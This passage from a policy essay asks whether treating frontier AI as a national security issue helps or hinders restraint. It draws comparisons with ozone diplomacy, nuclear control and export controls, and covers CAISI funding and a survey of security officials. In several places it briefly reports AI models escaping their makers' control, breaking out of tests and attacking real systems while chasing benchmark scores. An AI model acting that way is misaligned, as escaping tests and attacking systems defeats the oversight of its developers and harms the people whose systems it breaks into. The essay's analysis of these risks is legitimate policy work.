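Much of this money may never arrive. Only $1 billion of the group's $54.6 billion is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon wants mandatory funds. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the $46 billion in a separate package that Congress would have to pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called that plan "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the request into regular spending, including $9.4 billion for missile defence, and the Senate bill adds $3 billion for the autonomous group. Senator Chris Coons,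 the senior Democrat on the defence spending panel, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a headline carried by Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

Even a fraction of the request would far exceed CAISI's budget, but hardly any of the requested money is for restraint. Egan and colleagues drew up a budget that would give CAISI 100 staff and $59.2 million a year, or about 0.13% of the $46 billion. Their plan includes ten experts on cyber risks, ten on biology, ten to look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models and five on other foreign adversaries. Almost half of these specialists on particular dangers would be watching other countries, so security concerns can shape a safety budget too.

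The Multilateral Fund is a better model for funding restraint. Its first budget was about $53 million a year, close to what Egan and colleagues want for CAISI before adjusting for inflation. Governments tied the money to a treaty and used it only to pay for the switch away from banned chemicals, so funding didn't depend on part of a military budget reaching safety work. Congress could also fund AI testing through ordinary legislation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. Authorization only permits spending, so appropriators would still have to provide the money.

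### Whether military use lowers safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the push to use AI for national security makes AI less safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. Their argument is about risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure risks and let the public's representatives decide which ones to accept.

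Engineers turn such decisions into figures. In the strictest of four standard grades for safety equipment, an emergency shutdown system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times that somebody needs it. Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing like this for frontier AI, where companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" and give no number or definition. They think that the harm then follows in steps:

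1. Governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, so AI companies and safety organizations choose the thresholds themselves.
2. These companies and organizations invoke a race with China, which makes fast adoption look like a benefit to national security and caution look like a cost.
3. They borrow terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one specific use. Officials who recognize the term may approve a system that has never met the older standard.
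4. Companies keep their models secret and the armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders cannot catch the mistake.
5. Military safety standards influence civilian ones, so the weaker standards can spread.

Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. It tested general capabilities instead of safety in a particular use, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

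This is a good argument against letting AI projects skip the usual military tests, but a weaker one against involving security agencies at all. The strict thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West admire came out of the Cold War, partly from people who had built nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon has a demanding safety standard that it could apply to AI now. Khlaaf and Myers West also focus on how soldiers and spies use AI, but an agency can guard a company's model weights against theft without putting the model into a weapon.

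They are less persuasive when they treat the danger from the models themselves as speculative. According to ABC News, the White House Accord followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Thresholds for AI will need to cover that danger as well as faulty targeting software. And one lax pilot project does not establish that thresholds have fallen across the Pentagon. Showing that would require comparing the failure rates that military buyers accept for AI with those they accept for other equipment.

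### Whether an agency can limit what it wants

A simpler objection is that agencies rarely restrain a capability they want for themselves. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, described the mission as using the technology "to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain" (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). An official with that job has little reason to recommend that the United States do without a powerful model. The NSA has a similar conflict, because a software flaw that a model finds is both a weakness in American systems and a way into foreign ones.

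Nuclear power is a cautionary example. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics no longer trusted one body to do both jobs, and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The best reply is that someone other than a weapon's user can propose limits on it. Nixon and Reagan could each overrule their generals, and both had an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency whose officials were paid to argue for restraint. The American government has no equivalent for AI. Egan and colleagues propose something close to one, in which CAISI would lead on AI risks from inside the Commerce Department while the White House science office and the National Security Council jointly ran a working group. Under such an arrangement, security agencies would guard the model weights and collect intelligence, and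 a civilian body would argue for restraint.

CAISI is poorly placed to fill that role. It has lost two directors since April 2026, has no permanent replacement and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. Some people expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, but critics fear officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

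Both could turn out to be right, since the president's staff can offer access but not independence. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and the institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, yet it remains in the science department. A government can therefore give AI testers money and access to its leader without putting a security agency in charge of AI, though protection from foreign spies is much harder to get outside one.

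## The view that it depends on whether the threat is the technology or a rival state

Supporters of the third view of security framing think the important choice is whether officials see the danger in the technology or in a rival state. Guarding a model against spies and racing to build a stronger one both count as national security policy, but only the first restricts anything. A government that fears the technology has a reason to slow it down everywhere, including at home, while one that fears a rival has a reason to slow the rival down and speed up its own development.

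### Four statements about AI

Every security claim has two parts, a danger and someone or something in danger. People often fail to distinguish them because the danger is usually "an enemy" and what is in danger is usually "our country". In texts about AI, the two parts vary independently.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known statement presenting AI itself as a danger to humanity. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did several Chinese scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together, issued a similar warning in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed a "prudent international governance regime." Neither text presents a country as the danger, which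 is probably one reason people from rival countries could sign them.

In his 2023 order, President Biden also treated the technology as the danger, but his aim was to protect the United States. He asked officials to address AI's "most pressing security risks" in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 comes closer to treating rival states as the threat. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model does what its makers intend. The quoted claim doesn't mention a rival, but moving slowly is a risk to an army mainly if someone else is moving faster.

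In the fourth combination, a rival threatens something larger than a state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, comes closest to this in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wants to protect the "free world", represented by the United States, and he worries most that China or another adversary will steal the weights of a model that can do AI research.

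| | Danger to the state | Danger to humanity, or to something else larger than a state |
|---|---|---|
| **From the technology itself** | Biden's executive order (2023) | The extinction statement (2023) |
| **From a rival that wields it** | The Pentagon's AI strategy (2026) | Aschenbrenner's essay (2024) |

Aschenbrenner's essay fits its cell only loosely, because "the free world" excludes China's 1.4 billion people. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essay as national securitization. A clearer example would be the claim that a careless Chinese laboratory could lose control of a model and endanger everyone, including Chinese people.

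Supporters of this view expect restraint to be easier when the threat is the technology (the top row of the table) than when it is a rival state (the bottom row), even when the agencies and the vocabulary are the same.

### Ozone in the top row

CFCs from any country spread through the whole atmosphere, so a government that allowed them damaged its own ozone along with everyone else's. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes the ozone hole as a threat to the global commons, the parts of the world that no state owns. Diplomats had considered deliberate attacks on the ozone layer and mentioned them in notes to a 1977 convention against environmental warfare. But CFCs would have been useless as a weapon, because they work over decades and nobody can aim them.

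For ozone, it mattered less whether the danger was to the state or to humanity, because both views led to the same policy. UNEP spoke for the whole world, while Reagan's economists counted skin cancer deaths among Americans. Every country that ever produced ozone-depleting substances in significant amounts eventually joined the treaty, according to *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*.

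The harm from ozone depletion was shared, but unequally. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that industrialized countries at high latitudes had their own reasons to give up CFCs and began before the Protocol required it. On this account, they needed a treaty to stop countries nearer the equator from taking up production for profit. This oversimplifies the history, since the European Community was still resisting deep cuts in early 1987, but it explains why the main producers could also see themselves as victims.

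Climate change also belongs in the top row, since no state can aim carbon dioxide at an enemy, but governments have restrained carbon dioxide far less than CFCs. Legal Planet gives two reasons for the difference. The largest emitters per person are rich, high-latitude countries, while the worst harm is likely to fall on poorer, low-latitude ones. Ending CFC production also brought very large benefits for its cost, largely because substitutes were available or soon would be.

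Frontier AI is more like ozone depletion in who it would harm, because if an American company lost control of a model, Americans would probably be among the first people affected. But giving up the strongest models would be a large sacrifice, which makes AI more like climate change in that respect. Officials could therefore agree entirely that the technology is the danger and still decide that they would lose too much by holding it back.

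### Sears on why great powers fail to act

The political scientist Nathan Sears developed the fullest theory behind this view. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a kind of security policy that would protect humankind, and warned that a national security frame could make threats to humanity worse. His 2022 University of Toronto dissertation addressed why states so seldom act on such threats (Lecavalier, 2023).

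His argument concerns macrosecuritization, the attempt to win acceptance for a threat to something larger than a state. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody with standing, such as a group of scientists, presents a danger as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action that could avert it.
2. No world government exists to accept the claim or act on it, so the audience that counts is the great powers.
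3. Their leaders hear two competing accounts. In one, humanity is in danger and states must restrain themselves together. In the other, the nation is in danger from its rivals and must not fall behind.
4. If the first account prevails, the great powers can reach a consensus and act. If the second does, each puts its own power first and the response falls short, which Sears called macrosecuritization failure.

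Sears named three conditions that influence which account prevails: whether the distribution of power between states is stable, the power and interests of the people in each country who speak about the threat, and what political leaders already believe about threats. Failure follows when these conditions make fear of "the Other" stronger than fear of the shared danger.

He tested the theory on three detailed historical cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014). The atomic case shows the mechanism most clearly. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet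 Union wanted the bombs banned first, and suspected that Washington meant to keep its monopoly in the meantime. By the end of the year the talks had in effect failed. Both governments had good reason to fear the bomb, but each was more afraid that the other would be the only one to have it.

The three conditions fit this case well. The American monopoly on the bomb could not last, so power was about to shift. Scientists such as Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project and later wanted controls, lost influence to officials who wanted to keep the American lead. Neither Truman nor Stalin was inclined to trust the other.

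Sears also looked more briefly at other attempts, for a total of ten. Four of the ten count as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the idea that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet), limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, and the ban on biological weapons. The other six are atomic energy, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI, where the outcome is still undecided.

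This is good evidence that rivalry can wreck an agreement, but weaker evidence that rivalry is the main reason agreements fail. Three of the six unsuccessful cases are environmental, where no state can direct the harm at an enemy. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer another explanation based on nuclear weapons and climate change. They find that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, which suggests that leaders come to see a danger as permanent and stop expecting to remove it. This could happen between friendly countries too.

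The theory is also somewhat circular, because great powers that agree something threatens humanity and demands extraordinary action have already come close to taking that action. To show that the consensus causes the action, a researcher would have to identify the consensus first and then check whether leaders kept to it when doing so became difficult. The Soviet Union, for example, did not keep to the consensus on biological weapons.

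Another difficulty with counting ozone as a success is that the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol claimed no emergency powers, so they did not securitize anything under the Copenhagen School's definition. If their treaty counts as a success, then talk of a common danger can produce restraint without securitization, and Sears could have built his theory with less of the security vocabulary.

### When one country's security protects others

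Sears was mainly concerned with whether governments try to protect the nation or humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use his work but argue that the effect of securitization depends less on what a government wants to protect than on how it describes the threat and which measures it takes. On this view, even a purely selfish government could do the rest of the world some good.

This view draws on Buzan and Wæver's idea of linkage. National and global security are positively linked when states agree on what the threat is, and negatively linked when they see each other as the threat.

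On this view, limits meant to stop terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen are an example of a positive link, because they protect other countries too. Another example is a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen orders more carefully. Governments also share the motive, because every state wants to remain the only body on its territory able to use force on a large scale. National measures can come before a treaty, since one government can act more easily than a hundred can agree. Nixon, for example, gave up US biological weapons before diplomats negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

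A negative link begins when a government expects AI to determine which country leads the world. The race that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells predict follows from that expectation. So do strikes on data centres, because a government about to lose the race may conclude that waiting is its most dangerous option.

Their most interesting example is the protection of model weights from Chinese copying, which is useful despite its hostile motive because it also keeps out criminals. This weakens any simple rule that fear of a rival is bad for restraint, and it fits the best argument for involving security agencies, which was about theft.

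One test of such measures is whether a government would want its rival to copy them. Washington would welcome careful screening of DNA orders in China, and Chinese companies monitoring their models as American ones are asked to under the White House Accord. It would not welcome Chinese controls on exports to American chip makers, or a larger Chinese military AI budget. Protection of model weights is a mixed case, since American officials would like Chinese laboratories to keep their models away from criminals but perhaps not from American spies. A measure that passes this test can become part of an agreement, regardless of the rhetoric used to announce it. But it may still be burdensome, and a government in a hurry may drop it.

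### What security professionals say about losing control

If this view is right, putting security officials in charge of AI is dangerous mainly to the extent that they focus on rival states and overlook the technology. A survey from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gives some idea of which threat they focus on. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected answers from 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included civilian officials, military officers and academic or technical experts. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions on risks, warfare, policy and fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear weapons.

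When respondents ranked the main threats that advanced AI poses to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three. Automated disinformation followed with 51%, then security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handing over of human decisions to AI, with 39% each. Fifty-four percent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

Yet the same people gave high estimates of the danger from the technology itself.

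| Subject | What respondents answered |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median of 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Whether operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour | 48% said it depends entirely on implementation; 26% thought it difficult or impossible |
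| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | One in four gave 10% or more |
| Their estimate of catastrophe compared with the risk they would accept | Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit |

The first and third rows can be reconciled. Most respondents thought a loss of control fairly likely, but far fewer thought catastrophe as likely, so they must have had many milder failures in mind. The range in the first row is also very wide. Someone who answers 15% would probably want different policies from someone who answers 75%, and the median of 33% doesn't show this.

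Respondents also supported limits on their own side. Almost all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 70% supported bans on autonomous military action, and 56% supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons without human authorization. The institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, add in their foreword that respondents would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

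The survey is useful evidence that a career in security does not stop people from seeing dangers from the technology. But the sample is small, and more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical officials. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, supported the survey. However, respondents finished before OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts in late July of models that broke out of tests and attacked real systems, so those reports cannot have inflated the estimates.

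The survey is weaker evidence about what agencies will do. Many respondents know the Pentagon well, and a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but the Pentagon's strategy still ranks slowness as the greater risk. An officer who privately fears loss of control still works in a department whose budget and orders concern rivals, and agreeing to a red line on a questionnaire doesn't commit the officer to anything. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a "broad mandate for guardrails" but little confidence that institutions are prepared to deliver them.

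### Who gets to speak for humanity

In *Existential security*, a reply that borrows Sears's title, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that security talk becomes safer when it is about protecting humanity instead of the nation. Humanity has no government, so somebody has to decide what threatens it and how to respond. Hobson and Corry argue that in practice powerful states and experts would decide, and might pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They point out that people have committed a good deal of violence in the name of humanity and civilization, often against those they did not count as fully human.

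Hobson and Corry also question whether security practices can be extended to the whole planet without bringing national habits with them. Modern security institutions took shape in the 1940s around the survival of particular states, and they relied on secrecy and emergency powers. Risks, unlike threats, never entirely go away, so a government that treats every possible future harm to humanity as a security matter has no obvious point at which to stop. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which preventing the misuse of destructive technologies could require constant surveillance of everyone.

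The history of nuclear weapons supports them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limits a danger to the whole world and is the basis of one of the partial successes among Sears's ten cases. It also lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, at least for the time being, while its other members promise to do without them. India has always refused to sign, partly for that reason. A treaty that froze frontier AI at its present level could similarly preserve the lead of the United States and China in the name of protecting humanity.

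Rich countries also largely designed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty for everyone's benefit, but developing countries won a ten-year delay and then a fund to pay for the change. They could bargain because they were able to start producing CFCs themselves. Most countries have little such leverage over AI because they have no prospect of building a frontier model.

Another reply leaves humanity out of the argument. Lewis-Jones (2025) writes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that, with nuclear weapons, national security and the survival of civilization are often intertwined, because a state that ignores the larger danger also undermines its own survival. By the same reasoning, an American president could limit frontier AI simply to protect Americans. This argument belongs in the top left of the table, with Biden's order, and doesn't require anyone to speak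 for humanity. Relying on it for every danger would be a mistake, though, because some harms fall mostly on countries that have no say in the decision.

### When one system is both kinds of threat

The practical objection is that officials cannot choose between the rows, because the same model belongs in both. A model that can break into computer networks is a weapon if a rival uses it and a hazard if it breaks in unprompted. The models in the July incidents used real hacking skills to get out of their tests, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what will happen when an actual adversary, rather than a "confused" model chasing a benchmark score, directs such skills.

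Fear of the technology can also turn into fear of the rival. If American officials became convinced that any sufficiently advanced model would escape control, and China were training one, they would think their own survival depended on stopping it. That would give them an even stronger reason to attack the data centre than fear of losing a race would. The top row of the table is therefore safer only when both governments share this fear and each can see that the other is acting on it.

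Aschenbrenner thinks the United States needs a lead of one or two years so that it can pause at a crucial point, perhaps for six months, to make its systems safe. On his account, beating the rival makes caution about the technology possible. The argument is coherent, but it depends on the leader using its lead for safety. A government that has justified years of effort by the danger of falling behind will find it hard to announce that it is far enough ahead, particularly if it cannot measure the gap.

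The best answer to the objection is that officials can still choose measures when the threat is mixed. They can guard model weights and screen DNA orders without first deciding whether China or AI is the greater danger. They have to decide only when a measure would make their country lose its lead, as a long pause in training would. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect the decision to depend on how dangerous AI looks, how hostile the rival seems, and how much advantage a government expects from developing it first. Officials can influence the first two by how they talk, but they have much less influence over the third, which depends largely on how useful AI is to an army or an economy.

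## The view that framing follows military value, and why ozone was never securitized

The materialist view is that a technology's usefulness decides how tightly governments hold on to it, so the way officials describe it may matter very little. It holds that American officials treat frontier AI as a security matter because it helps soldiers, spies and hackers. Making CFCs gave a country almost no military advantage, so officials in the 1980s did not treat ozone depletion that way. On this view, the Montreal Protocol would have come out much the same even if the Pentagon had called CFCs a threat to the nation, and Washington would be no readier to give up AI if it started calling it a consumer safety problem.

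The view belongs to realism, the tradition in international relations that puts power and survival first. Realists long separated the "high politics" of war and defence from the "low politics" of trade and the environment. According to Hough, a traditional realist can consider pollution important and still rank it below the military defence of the state.

In the theory of technology treaties proposed by Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, framing is not a main cause. He argues that governments struggle to cooperate on a new technology because they are uncertain about it and because some are much better placed to exploit it. Cooperation becomes easier with time, but by then societies have come to depend on the technology. His theory fits AI well because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else and nobody knows how much their lead is worth.

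### Military value inside the two cases

The best evidence for the materialist view is that, within each case, security officials concentrated on the parts that were useful to them. In 1987 the Pentagon mainly sought special treatment for CFC-113 and halons, which it used. In American AI policy, the NSA sets the threshold for models that are good at hacking, while questions about jobs go to the Labor Department.

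This is good evidence about which agencies get involved, but weaker evidence about restraint. Halons were probably the ozone-depleting chemicals that armed forces least wanted to lose, because they put out fires in aircraft and tanks without harming the crew. Yet developed countries stopped producing them at the end of 1993, two years before they stopped producing CFCs. Military value did not keep production going, but it did let the armed forces keep using halons. They could accept the end of production because they kept stockpiles and recycled what they had.

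The atomic bomb is a harder case for the view that framing affects policy. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to examine why governments adopted and kept nuclear weapons. Many scientists and politicians called for international control on humanity's behalf. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and could not easily give it up.

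According to the same summary, one reason they still keep it is that people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, and the present generation enjoys most of that benefit while later generations carry much of the risk. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most did not list it among their country's biggest problems. A widespread belief in an existential threat therefore produced little restraint, as a materialist would expect. But framing could still have mattered, because persuasion had its best chance in the first few years, before the bomb became part of every defence plan.

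### Writers who wanted the environment to count as security

Ozone is a puzzle for the Copenhagen School because many people in the 1980s wanted to treat environmental damage as a security problem. Lester Brown of the Worldwatch Institute had argued for this in 1977. The 1980 Brandt Report, written by a commission on international development and quoted by E-IR, ranked irreversible damage to the biosphere among the greatest threats to peace and human survival. Hough recounts that George Kennan, the diplomat who had shaped the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in 1985 that the world's two supreme dangers were nuclear war and the effect of industry and overpopulation on natural resources.

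The table compares the best-known statements with the signing of the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

| Who | When | Time from the Protocol | Place of ozone in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Ullman, *Redefining Security* | Summer 1983 | Four years before | Not a leading example |
| Brundtland report | April 1987 | Five months before | A danger to health, in another part of the report |
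| Gorbachev, article in *Pravda* | 17 September 1987 | One day after | Not a leading example |
| Jessica Mathews, *Redefining Security* | Spring 1989 | About 18 months after | Named as a security concern |
| Norman Myers, *Environment and Security* | Spring 1989 | About 18 months after | Not a leading example |
| Al Gore, speeches and articles | Spring 1989 | About 18 months after | Named among the signs of crisis |

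Ullman, a Princeton professor, wanted governments to stop thinking of security as purely military. The Wilson Center summarizes his main worries as population growth, migration and competition for resources, especially fossil fuels. He defined a threat to national security as something that could drastically "degrade the quality of life" of a country's people within a fairly short time, or seriously narrow the choices open to its government or to private groups.

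Ullman's definition is much looser than the Copenhagen School's, since a country can survive a fall in its quality of life. It still fits ozone badly because it requires the harm to come within a short time, and the EPA's case in 1987 was about slow depletion and cancers spread over many decades. Ullman's article became the standard starting point for this kind of argument, but by the 1990s he was perhaps the most notable of the writers who had narrowed or withdrawn such proposals (Carnegie Endowment, 1997).

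The Brundtland report, *Our Common Future*, came from the UN's World Commission on Environment and Development, led by the Norwegian prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland. The commission could have made ozone a security issue. It considered a *Discussion paper on Chapter 11, 'Peace, security and environment'* (1986) in Moscow in December 1986, and a *Revised draft Chapter 11, 'Security, development and environment'* (1987) in Tokyo in February 1987. Both meetings fell within days of a negotiating round on CFCs. But the finished chapter, *Our Common Future, Chapter 11* (1987), begins with nuclear war as the gravest danger to the environment and then turns to conflicts over resources. Its most worrying global example is climate change. The report's warning about ozone appears in its overview, which mentions cancer and damage to ocean food chains.

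Soviet leaders began using the phrase "ecological security" around the time the treaty was signed. Mikhail Gorbachev used it in *Pravda* the day after the signing, and two weeks later in Murmansk he proposed environmental cooperation in the Arctic. In September 1988 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the UN General Assembly that the threat of environmental catastrophe had made the military view of security obsolete. Materialists can cite this as a strong example of language differing from policy, because the Soviet Union was not strict about CFCs. In Montreal its negotiators won a clause that let the country finish factories it had already planned.

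*Redefining Security* (Mathews, 1989) opens by claiming that the 1990s would require a new definition of national security that includes resources, the environment and population. Mathews, who had served on the National Security Council staff, listed ozone depletion among her main global concerns, along with climate change and deforestation. Gore, then a senator, gave a talk published in the National Research Council's *The Global Environment* (1989), subtitled "A National Security Issue". He also proposed a "strategic environment initiative", named after Reagan's missile defence programme. In March 1989 he wrote in *The New York Times* about an enormous hole opening in the ozone layer.

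Some people did try to securitize ozone, but the clearest attempts came after governments had signed the treaty. By the Copenhagen School's standard, most were partial securitizing moves at best, because they sought more money and attention for the environment and few asked to suspend any ordinary rule.

### Why nobody securitized ozone

Explaining why something did not happen is difficult, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov complain that scholars have generally neglected failed securitizations. Ozone is harder still, since hardly anyone tried before 1987. Five explanations are plausible:

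- Ozone depletion had no hostile adversary behind it.
- CFCs had almost no military value.
- Governments already had an ordinary way to regulate them.
- Security language about the environment mostly came after the treaty.
- The people who wanted a treaty preferred to argue about health.

The easiest explanation to test is that the idea of environmental security arrived too late to shape ozone policy. The dates support this for the years up to 1987, and Homer-Dixon (1991) still described the link between environment and security as something scholars had asserted recently. But governments agreed on a full phase-out of CFCs in London in 1990 and brought the date forward in Copenhagen in 1992. By then Mathews and Gore had argued that the environment was a security issue, the Cold War was ending and security officials were looking for new work, yet environment ministries still ran ozone policy.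 Late arrival therefore can't explain why ozone stayed out of the security frame after 1989.

Supporters of the treaty clearly argued from health, as the EPA and Reagan's economists did when they counted skin cancers. Reagan had a skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985, though nobody has shown that it affected his decision. The American papers do not show anyone proposing a security argument and the others rejecting it. Saying that officials "preferred" the health argument may be too strong, because with no enemy to point to, they would have argued from health anyway.

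The regulatory route explains only why officials did not ask for emergency powers to limit CFCs, since the EPA already had a law, a court deadline and a staff. It does little to explain why writers and politicians did not call ozone a security threat, which they could have done whatever powers the EPA had. American regulators also have powers over greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and politicians have still called climate change a security threat for decades.

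The absence of an adversary and the absence of military value are the hardest explanations to separate, because people usually worry about a weapon when an enemy has it. Death tolls do not determine which threats are treated as security issues. Hough puts deaths from pollution at over seven million a year and deaths from war and terrorism at about 170,000. McDonald's *Emergency measures? Terrorism and climate change on the security agenda* finds it puzzling that governments gave Islamist terrorism a so much higher priority than climate change, which threatens far more lives. Terrorism involves a deliberate enemy and climate change does not, so this comparison favours the adversary explanation.

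The best-known comparison that holds military value steady comes from Alexander Wendt, a leading critic of materialist theories. He observed in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that Americans find five North Korean nuclear weapons more threatening than 500 British ones. A materialist can correctly reply that the difference lies in what each government might do with its weapons. But anyone who gives that reply concedes that military usefulness is not enough to make a technology frightening, because people must also expect its owner to be hostile.

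A foreign culprit isn't enough to make an environmental problem a security issue either. Acid rain from American power stations damaged Canadian lakes in the 1980s and angered Canadians, but the two governments negotiated and signed an air quality agreement in 1991.

Covid-19 counts against both explanations. The virus was not a hostile government and had no military value, yet in 2020 governments closed borders, confined people to their homes and used the language of war. Covid-19 filled hospitals within weeks, whereas the cancers the EPA projected from ozone depletion would have appeared over a lifetime. This difference suggests a sixth explanation, that ozone depletion was too slow to feel like an emergency, which fits Ullman's insistence that a security threat does its damage in a short period.

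The lack of an adversary and the slowness of the harm seem to be the main reasons ozone depletion was not framed as a security issue. Officials needed no emergency measures because the EPA already had the power to act. The lack of military value probably matters more for explaining the later treaty, since no government lost a weapon by signing it.

### Whether the frame does anything by itself

The best test of this view would be a technology whose military value stayed the same while officials changed how they described it, and communications satellites come close. In 1996 President Clinton moved control over commercial satellite exports from the State Department, which licenses weapons, to the Commerce Department. Congress then learned that two American companies had helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches and might have taught China how to build better missiles. Congress returned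 the satellites to the munitions list, effective March 1999, and most stayed there until 2014.

The satellites hardly changed between 1996 and 1999, but the label made exporting them slower and more uncertain, and a European manufacturer began to advertise satellites without American parts. So the framing mattered, at least to the companies, and it did not follow from military value alone, since a scandal about a rival prompted it. But it restricted sales to foreigners without requiring the American armed forces to give anything up.

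With encryption, by contrast, the American government loosened its controls, classing strong commercial encryption as a munition until 1996 and removing most of the limits on exporting it in 2000. Strong encryption in foreign hands was no less of a problem for the NSA than before, but its commercial value had risen because people wanted to shop and bank online. This supports a broader materialism, in which money counts as well as military power, but gives little support to the narrow version.

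In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) tries to predict when securitization will succeed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. He divides AGI into two types. "Low" AGI is sold commercially to the public and is answerable to regulators and customers. "High" AGI is built for armies and intelligence services, and is secret and answerable to the state. He borrows the labels from the realists' distinction between high and low politics, but follows later work that treats this distinction as something politicians create by how they talk.

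His explanation relies on a psychological theory about distance. People think in concrete terms about things they deal with every day and in abstract terms about things far away. An engineer who works with a commercial model knows where it fails, so a claim that it threatens civilization has to compete with that experience. Hardly anyone has seen a rival's secret military system, so there is little to set against a frightening description of it. Max names three conditions that help politicians move a commercial technology into the security category:

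- The technology comes plausibly close to giving a decisive military advantage.
- Security agencies control the information, for instance by classifying it.
- Rivalry between states has already made audiences receptive.

Max's first condition is a modest form of the materialist view. The other two allow framing some influence of its own. In particular, an agency that classifies test results creates the distance that makes threats easier to believe, and the secrecy gives rivals new reasons for distrust. His examples are the American chip controls of 2022, which he counts as a successful securitization, and European resistance to American warnings about Chinese AI hardware.

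Max's paper presents concepts and predictions but no data to test them. Material interests could also explain the European example, since Europe has fewer frontier AI companies than the United States and does not compete with China for military leadership, so it has less to gain from treating AI as a weapon. His two types have also proved hard to separate. The models that worried American officials enough to give the NSA a role in 2026 were commercial models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Engineers' daily experience with these models did not calm fears, since some of the loudest warnings came from the engineers.

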